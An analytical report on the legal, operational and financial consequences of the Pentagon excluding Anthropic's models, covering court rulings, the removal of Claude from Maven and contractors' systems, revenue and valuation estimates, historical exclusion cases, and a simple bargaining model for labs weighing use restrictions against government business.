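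Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress wrote. The majority's reading covers so many ordinary products that the definition hardly limits the Secretary, and Congress would have had little reason to list sabotage and malicious code if almost any form of control were enough.

### Whether the reasoning reaches other labs

The majority's reasoning would apply to every frontier lab that trains its own models, because they all teach their models to refuse some requests and decide what goes into the next version.

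In one respect, OpenAI fits the definition better than Anthropic does. Its classifiers can block requests while a model is running, which Anthropic couldn't do on the Department's systems. If motive doesn't matter, OpenAI's friendlier relationship with the Department is irrelevant.

Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk, since Google still trains Gemini. xAI has apparently accepted the Department's terms without public exceptions, so officials have no current reason to exclude it, but a later administration might distrust xAI's owner as much as this one has distrusted Anthropic's leaders. Companies that supply open models are probably the least exposed, because the Department can keep and retrain its own copies.

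Anthropic's case is different because it refused a term that the Department called essential and had disagreed with the Department about a military operation. The majority relied on both facts, so a court could uphold this exclusion without approving the exclusion of a lab that had accepted every term and never disagreed with the Department. These differences would help such a lab contest the findings of necessity, but they wouldn't take it outside the definition.

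The First Amendment still provides some protection. The majority distinguished Anthropic's refusal of a contract term from its support for regulation, so it didn't say that the Department may exclude a lab for its opinions alone. But a lab's views on military AI will often affect the terms it asks for, and an official who dislikes those views can cite the terms as the reason for excluding the lab.

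CCIA, a trade group speaking about its own members' business, warns that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to force contract terms on suppliers. No court has yet upheld an exclusion over something as ordinary as a user limit, but the warning fairly describes what the definition now allows, at least in the D.C. Circuit, which hears every challenge under this law.

### What remains in force, and the appeals

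Lin's ruling cancels the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. It also stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Five agencies that had taken only interim steps won on a narrower claim about whether they had issued final orders but lost on the constitutional claims. All of them remain free to drop Claude for lawful reasons. Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day pause before the injunction took effect.

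She had no power over the designation under the 2018 law, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves it fully in force. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it can't use that designation to control their work for other customers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and challenges the panel's conclusions on notice, due process and retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

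The request for a rehearing by the full court was apparently still open on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few requests of this kind, but the conflict with Lin's ruling and the dissent make this request stronger than most. Even if the court grants it, the exclusion will remain in force during the rehearing unless the judges suspend it.

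On April 2, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, which reviews decisions from California. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final ruling has since replaced the preliminary order, so the Ninth Circuit may have little left to decide in this appeal. The government had 60 days to appeal the final judgment, but it isn't clear whether it did. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the two appeals courts would disagree about whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its speech, and the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take up the question.

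## Removing an excluded model from government systems

The military and its contractors had to carry out Anthropic's exclusion while the company challenged it in court. In a memorandum dated March 6, Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Some accounts date the memorandum March 5, but CBS News obtained a copy and reported the March 6 date in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

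Davies told officials to start with the most important systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify by the deadline that they had complied, as Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

On April 2, Davies issued a second memorandum that restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline from September 2 to September 29. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Judge Lin had suspended the Section 3252 designation a week earlier, so Davies probably wanted her order to rest on the Department's ordinary freedom to choose its suppliers.

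Much of the new period went on passing the order down. The dates for contractors of the Air Force Research Laboratory show how:

| Date | Days since the second memorandum | Step |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | 49 | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long |
| July 9 | 98 | The laboratory sends contractors a formal notice |
| August 1 | 121 | Contractors must report where they use Anthropic's products |
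| September 1 | 152 | Contractors must have removed them |
| September 29 | 180 | The Department's own deadline |

The laboratory seems to have told some contractors earlier. A contractor that first heard on July 9 had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it. The laboratory wanted the last four weeks for paperwork and contract changes.

### Finding every use

A hypothetical company makes maintenance software for the Air Force and sells a version to airlines. Its staff have Claude subscriptions. One feature of the software sends questions about repair manuals to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The company's designers use a design tool with Claude built in, and its programmers used Claude to write some of the code.

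| Use of Claude | How the company can find it | What removal involves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff subscriptions | Invoices and account lists | Moving staff on defense work to another model |
| Feature that calls Claude through the cloud | Cloud bills and the software's own settings | Connecting another model, rewriting its instructions and retesting the feature |
| Design tool | Asking the company that makes it | Waiting for that company to offer another model, or changing tools |
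| Code that Claude wrote | Asking the programmers, if no one kept records | Possibly nothing, possibly rewriting it |

The company controls the first two uses but depends on its supplier for the design tool. Figma, which makes design software, disclosed in May that it had built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. It said Anthropic's designation might hurt its sales to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

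Figma said in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, that it might have to run "redundant model integrations" for customers who rule out a particular model, and that it might not be able to do this on their timetable or with all the same features. Figma also has large purchase commitments with a few model providers, so dropping one of them for its government customers wouldn't necessarily save money. Its revenue of $333 million in the first quarter of 2026 came from all its customers, so it doesn't show how much was at risk.

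Code is harder to deal with, because canceling Claude doesn't remove the code it has already written. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that contractors may also struggle to ensure their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

It's unclear whether code that Claude wrote for a contractor counts as an Anthropic product. The Department's fear about future versions of Claude doesn't apply to finished code, because Anthropic can't alter it and the contractor's engineers can inspect it. That is a good argument for keeping the code after a normal security review. The same argument applies to an intelligence summary that Claude wrote in January. Analysts may since have used that summary in a dozen other reports, and nobody could realistically trace and delete every use.

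But a contractor may have to disclose that it used an excluded model even if it keeps the code. The standard contract clause for the 2018 law requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it delivered an excluded product to the government or used one to perform the contract, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The contractor must report what it finds within three business days and submit a plan for fixing the problem within ten. The clause also applies to subcontractors.

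### Deciding which uses the order covers

Hegseth's post of February 27 would have required the software company to stop using Claude for its airline customers as well. Anthropic replied at once that he had no authority to forbid that use. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher largely agreed in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), but warned that officials could still enforce the post informally.

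Some defense technology firms dropped Claude within days, McNamee reported for Capital Brief. But Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to Fortune (2026). Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on a single model supplier for any of its work. Microsoft and Lockheed have large legal departments and are hard for the Pentagon to replace, so they could read the order narrowly at less risk. A small firm with one military customer had more reason to give up Claude entirely.

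In its July notice, the laboratory called for "the removal of all products and services provided by Anthropic", although the government had long since limited the ban to defense work. Breaking Defense understood the notice to cover use anywhere in a contractor's systems. An official may have written it broadly only to be safe, but a contractor that took it literally would have removed Claude from work the law didn't cover.

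The Justice Department said contractors could still write software with Claude under a general license, but this assurance applied only to the Section 3252 designation. The designation under the 2018 law and Davies's memorandum covered contractors' work for the Pentagon more generally, so relying on the assurance alone would have been a mistake.

The rulings also kept changing the software company's position:

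| Date | What was in force | Its Air Force work | Its airline business |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Both designations, Hegseth's post, and a September 2 deadline | Find and report uses of Claude, and prepare a replacement | Lawful, but Hegseth's post forbids it |
| April 10 | The designation under the 2018 law, and a September 29 deadline | Continue the removal | Free to use Claude |
| October 1 | The same designation, upheld on appeal | No Claude without an exemption | Free to use Claude |

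On March 10, the sensible course for contractors was to look for Claude in all their systems but remove it only from defense work. Mayer Brown advised them to get legal advice before doing anything they couldn't easily reverse if a court blocked the designation. Judge Lin blocked it on March 26, but a contractor that stopped preparing then would have lost time, because the other designation stayed in force.

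In April, contractors may have been working toward the wrong deadline, since the September 29 date didn't become public until July. By October 1 it was clearer that the company had to be able to certify that it no longer used Claude in its Air Force work, but could use it in work for airlines and, if its contracts allowed, for civilian agencies.

### Replacing Claude in Maven

The best-known replacement was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which officers use to analyze intelligence and plan strikes. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task for the military was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports and summarize what mattered.

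On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving US operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On March 20, a colonel said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). The Corps either had less to replace or was more willing to go without the model.

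In June, the Department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Emil Michael told reporters on September 10 that all the Palantir work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. Together, these accounts suggest that Maven finished switching around June or July, four or five months after Hegseth's order.

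Some of the change was probably simple. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that people who build AI applications on the company's software can pick the model they use (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). If an application sends a model a document and asks for a summary, another model can do the same job with few changes.

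Palantir had built Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had to rebuild some of the software with another company's AI, according to the news site Circlo, which was summarizing earlier reporting. Circlo's account doesn't make clear whether the problem was code that Claude had written or workflows designed around its answers. The workflows seem likelier to need rebuilding, since finished code keeps running without the tool that wrote it.

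A replacement also has to pass security reviews before it reaches a classified system. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Users then have to learn how the new model fails, so their work can be less reliable for a while even if the new model is as accurate as the old one.

In a hypothetical example, officers use Claude to sort 1,000 intelligence reports, and it misses something important in 20 of them. After months of using it, the officers know where to look and catch 15 of the 20 mistakes. The replacement model also makes 20 mistakes, but on different kinds of reports, and at first the officers catch only five. The number of mistakes that reach a commander rises from five to 15. Testing the models alone would show no difference, so retesting should include the people who use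 the model.

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. They may well have been right about the versions they used, but the Department had little reason to update a product it was removing, so they may have been comparing new ChatGPT models with a Claude that was months old.

Sankar said the replacement had no operational impact. Circlo reported that some staff had gone back to analyzing large datasets by hand in Excel, and that losing Claude Code had frustrated Pentagon developers. Both accounts could be true if the disruption was temporary or mostly outside Maven. Sankar had a commercial reason to play down any disruption, because Palantir sells the ability to switch models.

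### The deadline, the exceptions and the cost

The Department missed its first two deadlines. Hegseth's six-month deadline passed on August 27, and the 180-day deadline in Davies's first memorandum passed on September 2. On September 10, about 90% of the classified work had been moved, and Michael expected the Department to finish by the end of the month.

The Pentagon may have met the final deadline of September 29. On October 11, Sankar said of Anthropic's AI there, "It's already been replaced," but he didn't say when the last use ended. He would know about Maven, but perhaps not about every classified system. Neither his statement nor Michael's covers the thousands of contractors who had to certify their own removal, and there is no public count of how many did so on time. Some were reportedly "slow-rolling" the change and still building workflows with Claude before the deadline. That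 would have been a reasonable gamble if they expected Anthropic to win in court, but they had more to replace when Anthropic lost.

Only Davies could grant exceptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative, and applicants had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. These conditions favored the critical systems she had told officials to clear first. That makes some sense if she worried most about those systems, both about having Claude in them and about losing it suddenly. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests", but no exemption is publicly known. The NSA may have needed one if it was still using Anthropic's Mythos model after September 29, since the memorandum covered all Department systems.

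The Department hasn't published the total cost of the removal. Rebuilding parts of Palantir's Maven software presumably cost far less than the value of the Maven contracts, which is more than $1 billion according to Circlo. Access to Claude during the transition should have cost little, because Anthropic offered to supply its models at a nominal price, with engineers to support them, for as long as the Department needed and allowed it.

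Most of the expense was probably staff time spent on searching, rebuilding and testing. Contractors may be able to pass some of it back to the government. Mayer Brown advised them to document any effect on cost and schedule, because it could justify an equitable adjustment, a change to the contract's price or terms to cover the extra work. Those claims could take years to settle, so the Department may not yet know what the removal cost.

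## Estimating what an exclusion costs a lab and what its rivals gain

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was small compared with the company's other business, but Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Their estimate is much larger than the agreement's value because an exclusion can cost a lab money in four ways: the government stops buying from it, defense contractors drop its models, commercial customers with no military work become wary of it, and investors may demand better terms. Estimating each loss separately makes it easier to see which estimates have good evidence behind them.

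### Direct contracts

The two-year agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic had annualized revenue of roughly $14 billion, according to Particle News. Annualized revenue, also called a run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if its latest sales continued at the same pace. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue ($100 million ÷ $14 billion). About 16 months of the agreement remained when Hegseth broke with the company, so Anthropic could have lost at most about $140 million.

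Anthropic also sells to other parts of the government. In court declarations, its executives cut their 2026 forecast for recurring public-sector revenue from over $500 million to about $350 million, according to *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*. That $150 million reduction is about 1.1% of the February run rate.

In the October prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic put government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This figure is hard to compare with the executives' forecast of $500 million, which was 3.6% of the February run rate, because the forecast was for a year in which Anthropic expected to grow quickly. The forecast may also have included sales to agencies through Palantir or a cloud provider, which might not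 count as agency contracts.

"Less than 1%" is also a loose limit because Anthropic is growing so fast. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One percent of annual sales would be $55 million at the earlier pace and $678 million at the later one. On any of these measures, Anthropic could lose all its direct government business and remain about the same size.

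### Sales through defense contractors

Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Department if the government's actions stood, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's ruling doesn't include a dollar figure for that revenue, but the executives said "hundreds of millions" of dollars of expected 2026 revenue were at risk. If that means $300 million, the loss would be $150 million to $300 million, or 1.1% to 2.1% of the February run rate.

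The range is wide mainly because contractors could read the orders in different ways. Suppose a contractor spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $2 million for defense work. Anthropic loses $2 million if the contractor follows only the formal designations, and the full $10 million if it obeys Hegseth's much broader post of February 27. Even a contractor that reads the orders narrowly might drop Claude everywhere, because running one model for defense work and another for everything else is inconvenient.

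There is good evidence that contractors reacted. The government did not dispute that contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude and that many wanted to end it. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

The clearest case is outside defense, where a partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Neither designation covered that agency, but Trump's order did. Judge Lin suspended the order in March, but by then the partner had presumably paid for much of the switch, so it had little reason to switch back.

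### Commercial customers who take fright

More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". The executives also described specific deals. The list below combines figures from two summaries of their declarations, *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* and *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales, harm reputation*.

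| Business affected | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One deal | $15 million | The customer paused it |
| Deals with two financial firms | $80 million combined | The firms refused to sign without a right to cancel unilaterally |
| One client's deal | $10 million | The client cut it to $5 million |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | The dispute disrupted them |
| Expected future sales | More than $100 million | Anthropic counted them as lost |

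The $15 million and $80 million deals may be part of the $180 million in disrupted talks. The total would be about $285 million if they are and about $380 million if they are not. Those totals are 2.0% to 2.7% of the February run rate, but the share lost in 2026 would be smaller if some of the deals covered several years.

Some of this money was only delayed. A customer that pauses a deal may come back, and the two financial firms were still willing to buy if they could cancel freely. That right is a drawback for the lab, because it commits to buying computing capacity years ahead and would like its customers to commit too.

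The forecast of billions came from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. He considered the whole business, "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading" of the government's actions, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even a loss of $2 billion would be five to seven times the value of the listed deals, so the forecast depended mostly on his judgment about customers who had not yet acted.

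Anthropic described the danger differently to its customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, a public statement published on March 5, Amodei (2026) assured them that the designation left the "vast majority" unaffected. Four days later, the company sued and submitted Rao's forecast. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Amodei described what the designation legally covered and Rao predicted what frightened customers would do. But each statement also suited its audience, because Anthropic wanted to calm its customers and alarm a judge.

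### Access to capital

A frontier lab has to pay for computing long before its customers pay for the resulting model. By March, Anthropic had earned more than $5 billion in total sales and spent more than $10 billion training and running its models. It depended on investors to cover the difference, and some of them had raised concerns similar to those of its customers. The executives warned that raising money would become more expensive.

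This loss could be the largest of the four, and it's the hardest to observe. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, so the new investors received about 6.7% of the company. If the dispute had reduced the valuation by 5%, to about $917 billion, the same $65 billion would have bought 7.1%. The existing shareholders would have given up an extra 0.35% of the company, worth more than $3 billion. That is over 30 times the most the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic in an average year.

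Anthropic was worth about $380 billion in early March, according to BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026), and its valuation rose about two and a half times in three months while the government was calling it a security risk. Nobody could detect a 5% discount in a valuation changing that quickly.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November is better evidence, because by then the D.C. Circuit had upheld the remaining designation and buyers knew it was in force. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The next day, Anthropic set the price at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it, including SpaceX's $75 billion IPO in June, according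 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day.

Investors might have paid even more without the dispute, but Anthropic clearly wasn't short of capital. It had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

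The estimates so far look like this:

| Source of loss | Possible loss | Share of February run rate | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector sales | $150 million | 1.1% | Fair: a revised internal forecast |
| Defense contractors | $150–300 million | 1.1–2.1% | Weak: depends on an assumed $300 million at risk |
| Commercial customers | $285–380 million | 2.0–2.7% | Fair for the deals, but some may have recovered |
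| Capital | More than $3 billion, borne by shareholders | Not a loss of revenue | Very weak: assumes a 5% discount |

The three revenue losses add up to between $585 million and $830 million, or 4% to 6% of the February run rate. That is well short of "multiple billions". Some customers may appear in more than one row, and others may have left without telling Anthropic why.

### Forecasts and results

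Anthropic's sales grew faster after the ban than almost anyone could have expected in February.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | Not given |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | +47% |

The ban came two-thirds of the way through the first quarter, and revenue more than doubled in the second, the first full quarter after it. Rijo reported that in the 12 months to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including any who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much as they had then.

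Growth slowed in the third quarter, but probably not because of the designation. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the models, since users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A separate government action may also have contributed. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

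Anthropic's growth does not prove that the exclusion did no harm, because nobody knows what its revenue would have been otherwise. The company took in $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters combined. If the exclusion had reduced its sales by 5%, it would otherwise have taken in $30 billion, and the loss would be $1.5 billion. The quarterly figures would still show very fast growth.

Rao's forecast of billions in lost revenue could have been right. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matched the third quarter's, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion, and a loss of $2 billion would be about 4% of what it could have earned. The same loss seemed much larger when Rao made the forecast because it was about 10% of Anthropic's run rate, which had just passed $19 billion, according to BingX.

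A shortage of computing capacity probably reduced what the exclusion cost Anthropic. Particle News reported in June that demand had strained the company's computing supply, and in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. When a customer leaves, a lab in that position can sell the freed capacity to someone else or rent less of the expensive kind. Losing the same customers would cost a lab with idle machines far more.

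Anthropic's good results also don't show that Rao was wrong about the effect of a complete ban lasting all year. Anthropic feared losing billions if it could no longer do any business with federal agencies or defense contractors. But Trump's order and Hegseth's post were in force for only 27 days before Lin suspended them, and the designation that survived was much narrower.

Rao's forecast was still weak evidence when he made it. To win an early court order, a company has to show that it will suffer harm that money can't easily repair later, so Anthropic had an incentive to describe the danger as large and permanent. Rao told the court that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". Executives who lie under oath risk prosecution, so their statements about particular deals are fairly reliable. That risk does little to make predictions reliable, because nobody can prove that Rao didn't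 believe "multiple billions". The D.C. Circuit, which considered the dispute at the same early stage, was much less worried about the company's finances.

Anthropic's prospectus may overstate the risks, because companies can be sued for failing to warn investors about a danger, and their lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. It also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

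The word "may" means Anthropic probably hadn't identified a material loss by October, because a company can mislead investors by describing a past loss as hypothetical. But for a company earning $17 billion a quarter, a loss of several hundred million dollars might not be material.

### What rivals gained

Rivals' direct gain in government revenue was probably modest. If OpenAI, Google and xAI equally split the entire $150 million that Anthropic cut from its public-sector forecast, each would receive $50 million a year. Their July 2025 Pentagon agreements also had ceilings of $200 million each, so they would have needed new agreements or higher ceilings to earn much more.

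The Pentagon's usage moved much faster than these sums suggest. By mid-June, the Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). But workflows vary widely in size, so that share doesn't measure how much spending moved. One workflow might be a command system that thousands of officers use all day, and another a tool that summarizes a weekly report. Some of the work may also have gone to cheaper models or to open ones that the government runs itself.

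Rivals' filings don't show how much they gained from the exclusion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors before its IPO that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the government, so this statement is almost no help in estimating how much more xAI earned from Grok because of Claude's removal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report its military AI sales separately.

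Anthropic's three main rivals probably gained more from their improved position than from the revenue, because they can now compete for classified work for years. They may also have won some of the commercial customers who left Anthropic, such as the partner that served the Food and Drug Administration, but there is no public count of these customers.

OpenAI's gains hurt it somewhat with consumers. On February 28, the day after the ban, Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US ranking, with Gemini further down. Many people evidently sympathized with Anthropic, or were at least curious about a company the President had just attacked.

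A free download earns nothing by itself, so the gain depends on how many of these people became paying customers. A customer paying $20 a month, a typical price for a chatbot subscription, brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would have needed about 417,000 new subscribers to replace $100 million a year from the Pentagon. That seems possible for an app at the top of the ranking, but a ranking doesn't show how many people subscribed or how long they stayed.

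OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in late March, and Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's two months later, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). Investors therefore didn't treat OpenAI as the winner. OpenAI did gain ground on Anthropic in the third quarter, apparently because of a better model.

### Kaspersky, Huawei, Xiaomi and Acronis

The United States had excluded technology companies before, and some of them never recovered. The earlier cases discussed here all involve foreign companies, so they are imperfect guides to what happens to an American lab.

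Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, is the best example of a company that sold little to the government but lost a lot of other business after it was excluded. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove its products, and Congress banned them across the government that December. Kaspersky told a court that its federal licenses were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its annual US sales. But Best Buy stopped selling its software, and its North American sales fell by about a quarter in 2018. Its worldwide revenue still grew slightly that year, because customers elsewhere were less concerned. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of its software to anyone in the United States, and Kaspersky closed its American business.

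Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, lost far more, but mostly because of a different kind of restriction. Congress barred agencies from buying its equipment in 2018, and its worldwide revenue continued to grow for two years. After the Commerce Department cut off its access to advanced chips in 2020, Huawei could no longer make many of its best phones, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Revenue took until 2024 to mostly recover, helped by a large home market and chips made in China.

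Xiaomi, another Chinese phone maker, recovered within months. In January 2021, the Pentagon put it on a list of companies linked to the Chinese military. The listing would have forced American investors to sell their shares, but Xiaomi could still buy chips and sell phones. Its share price fell by about 10% in a day. In March, a federal judge blocked the listing after finding the evidence too weak, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove the company. Xiaomi's revenue grew by about a third that year.

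The first published order under the 2018 supply chain law concerned Acronis, a Swiss company that makes backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence issued it in September 2025, and it applied to intelligence agencies and some highly sensitive systems. Acronis is a private company, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order drove away commercial customers. The order attracted little public attention, which may have protected the company because customers who didn't hear about the exclusion wouldn't have left over it.

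In these cases, the size of the government contract does little to predict the damage to the company. Kaspersky had almost no federal revenue but lost its whole American business. Huawei's decline began when it could no longer buy what it needed. The damage lasted when the government also restricted private trade, or when customers believed the product was dangerous. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and is easy to replace, so a customer with even a slight doubt about Kaspersky had good reason to switch.

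Anthropic had several advantages over Kaspersky. Its customers could see that the dispute was about contract terms, not a flaw in Claude, and some agencies began using Mythos during the dispute. Many companies had built their work around Claude and would have had to spend money to switch. Like Xiaomi, Anthropic quickly got a court order against the broadest restrictions.

Kaspersky's history is still a reason for caution, because the ban that ended its American business came almost seven years after the first federal ban. In June, the government briefly restricted private sales of only two Anthropic models, but this gave the company's customers a better reason to worry than the loss of a Pentagon contract did. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so a complete shutdown of its models would have cost it more in one day than the Pentagon agreement could have brought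 in during an average year.

A smaller lab would be much more vulnerable to the same exclusion. Suppose it has $500 million in annual sales, $100 million of which comes from the Pentagon, and enough cash for six months. An exclusion would immediately remove a fifth of its revenue, just when it needed to raise more money from investors. Anthropic waited 27 days for Lin's first order and six months for her final ruling, so the smaller lab could run out of money before winning the same case.

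## How the threat of exclusion changes what labs accept and say

A lab that could lose government business over a restriction should keep the restriction if V > p × C, where V is the restriction's value to the lab, p is how much keeping it raises the chance of exclusion, and C is what the lab would lose if excluded. V includes the trust the restriction earns the lab from other customers and staff, and how much the lab's leaders would give up to avoid a use they think is wrong.

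### A lab that needs the money and one that doesn't

Suppose two labs each sell $10 billion a year, and one gets 1% of its sales from the government while the other gets 30%. Assume that the restriction accounts for 3% of each lab's other sales, because some customers trust a lab more for having it. The restriction then brings in $297 million a year for the first lab and $210 million for the second. These figures are guesses and are for sales, not profit.

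The cost depends on how far the exclusion spreads. In the narrowest case, the lab loses only its government contracts. It might also lose 4% of its other sales, which is about the middle of the estimates for Anthropic's contractors and commercial customers, or 10% in a bad case.

| What the lab loses | Cost to the 1% lab | Highest chance of exclusion it would accept | Cost to the 30% lab | Highest chance of exclusion it would accept |
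|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts only | $100 million | Any, even certainty | $3.0 billion | 7% |
| Contracts and 4% of other sales | $496 million | 60% | $3.28 billion | 6% |
| Contracts and 10% of other sales | $1.09 billion | 27% | $3.7 billion | 6% |

If the government only stops buying, the lab that gets 1% of its revenue from government contracts keeps its restriction, because the restriction is worth $297 million to it and the contracts are worth $100 million. The lab that gets 30% gives in once the chance of losing its contracts reaches 7%, and the added threat of scaring off its private customers hardly changes its decision. A broad exclusion therefore mainly puts pressure on labs that don't need the government's money.

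Anthropic is close to the 1% lab, but on these numbers it should still have given in. Hegseth had told its leaders that he would designate the company if it refused. If they believed him, p was close to 100%, and even the loss in the middle row would have exceeded what the restriction earned. They may have thought he was bluffing, or expected a court to stop him. They may also have valued the two limits far above any sales those limits brought in, which would fit Amodei's statement that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

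Most of Anthropic's conflicts with the White House also strengthened its reputation with the engineers it wanted to recruit, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*.

Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders some freedom to act on their principles. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under the structure it set up for its public offering, trustees with no financial stake choose most of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's business back would find it hard to force the company to drop a limit.

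### How substitutes change the bargain

The Department makes a similar comparison. Suppose it has only one model, unrestricted use of that model is worth $100 million a year to it, and replacing the model would cause $500 million of disruption. A threat to exclude the supplier is then hard to believe. If the Department already runs three comparable models, replacing one might cost $50 million, and the supplier should take the threat seriously.

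Having more suppliers protects the Department, but it makes it harder for any one supplier to insist on a limit on how its model is used, because the Department can buy from a competitor. If every supplier insists on the same limit, switching would not remove it. A supplier's bargaining power over a limit therefore depends on how many capable competitors would sell without it.

Labs would find it hard to maintain a shared limit on which government terms they accept. The first lab to accept terms the others refuse can win their work, and an explicit agreement among competitors to refuse those terms could violate antitrust law. Each lab can announce the same limit independently, but any of them can later drop it.

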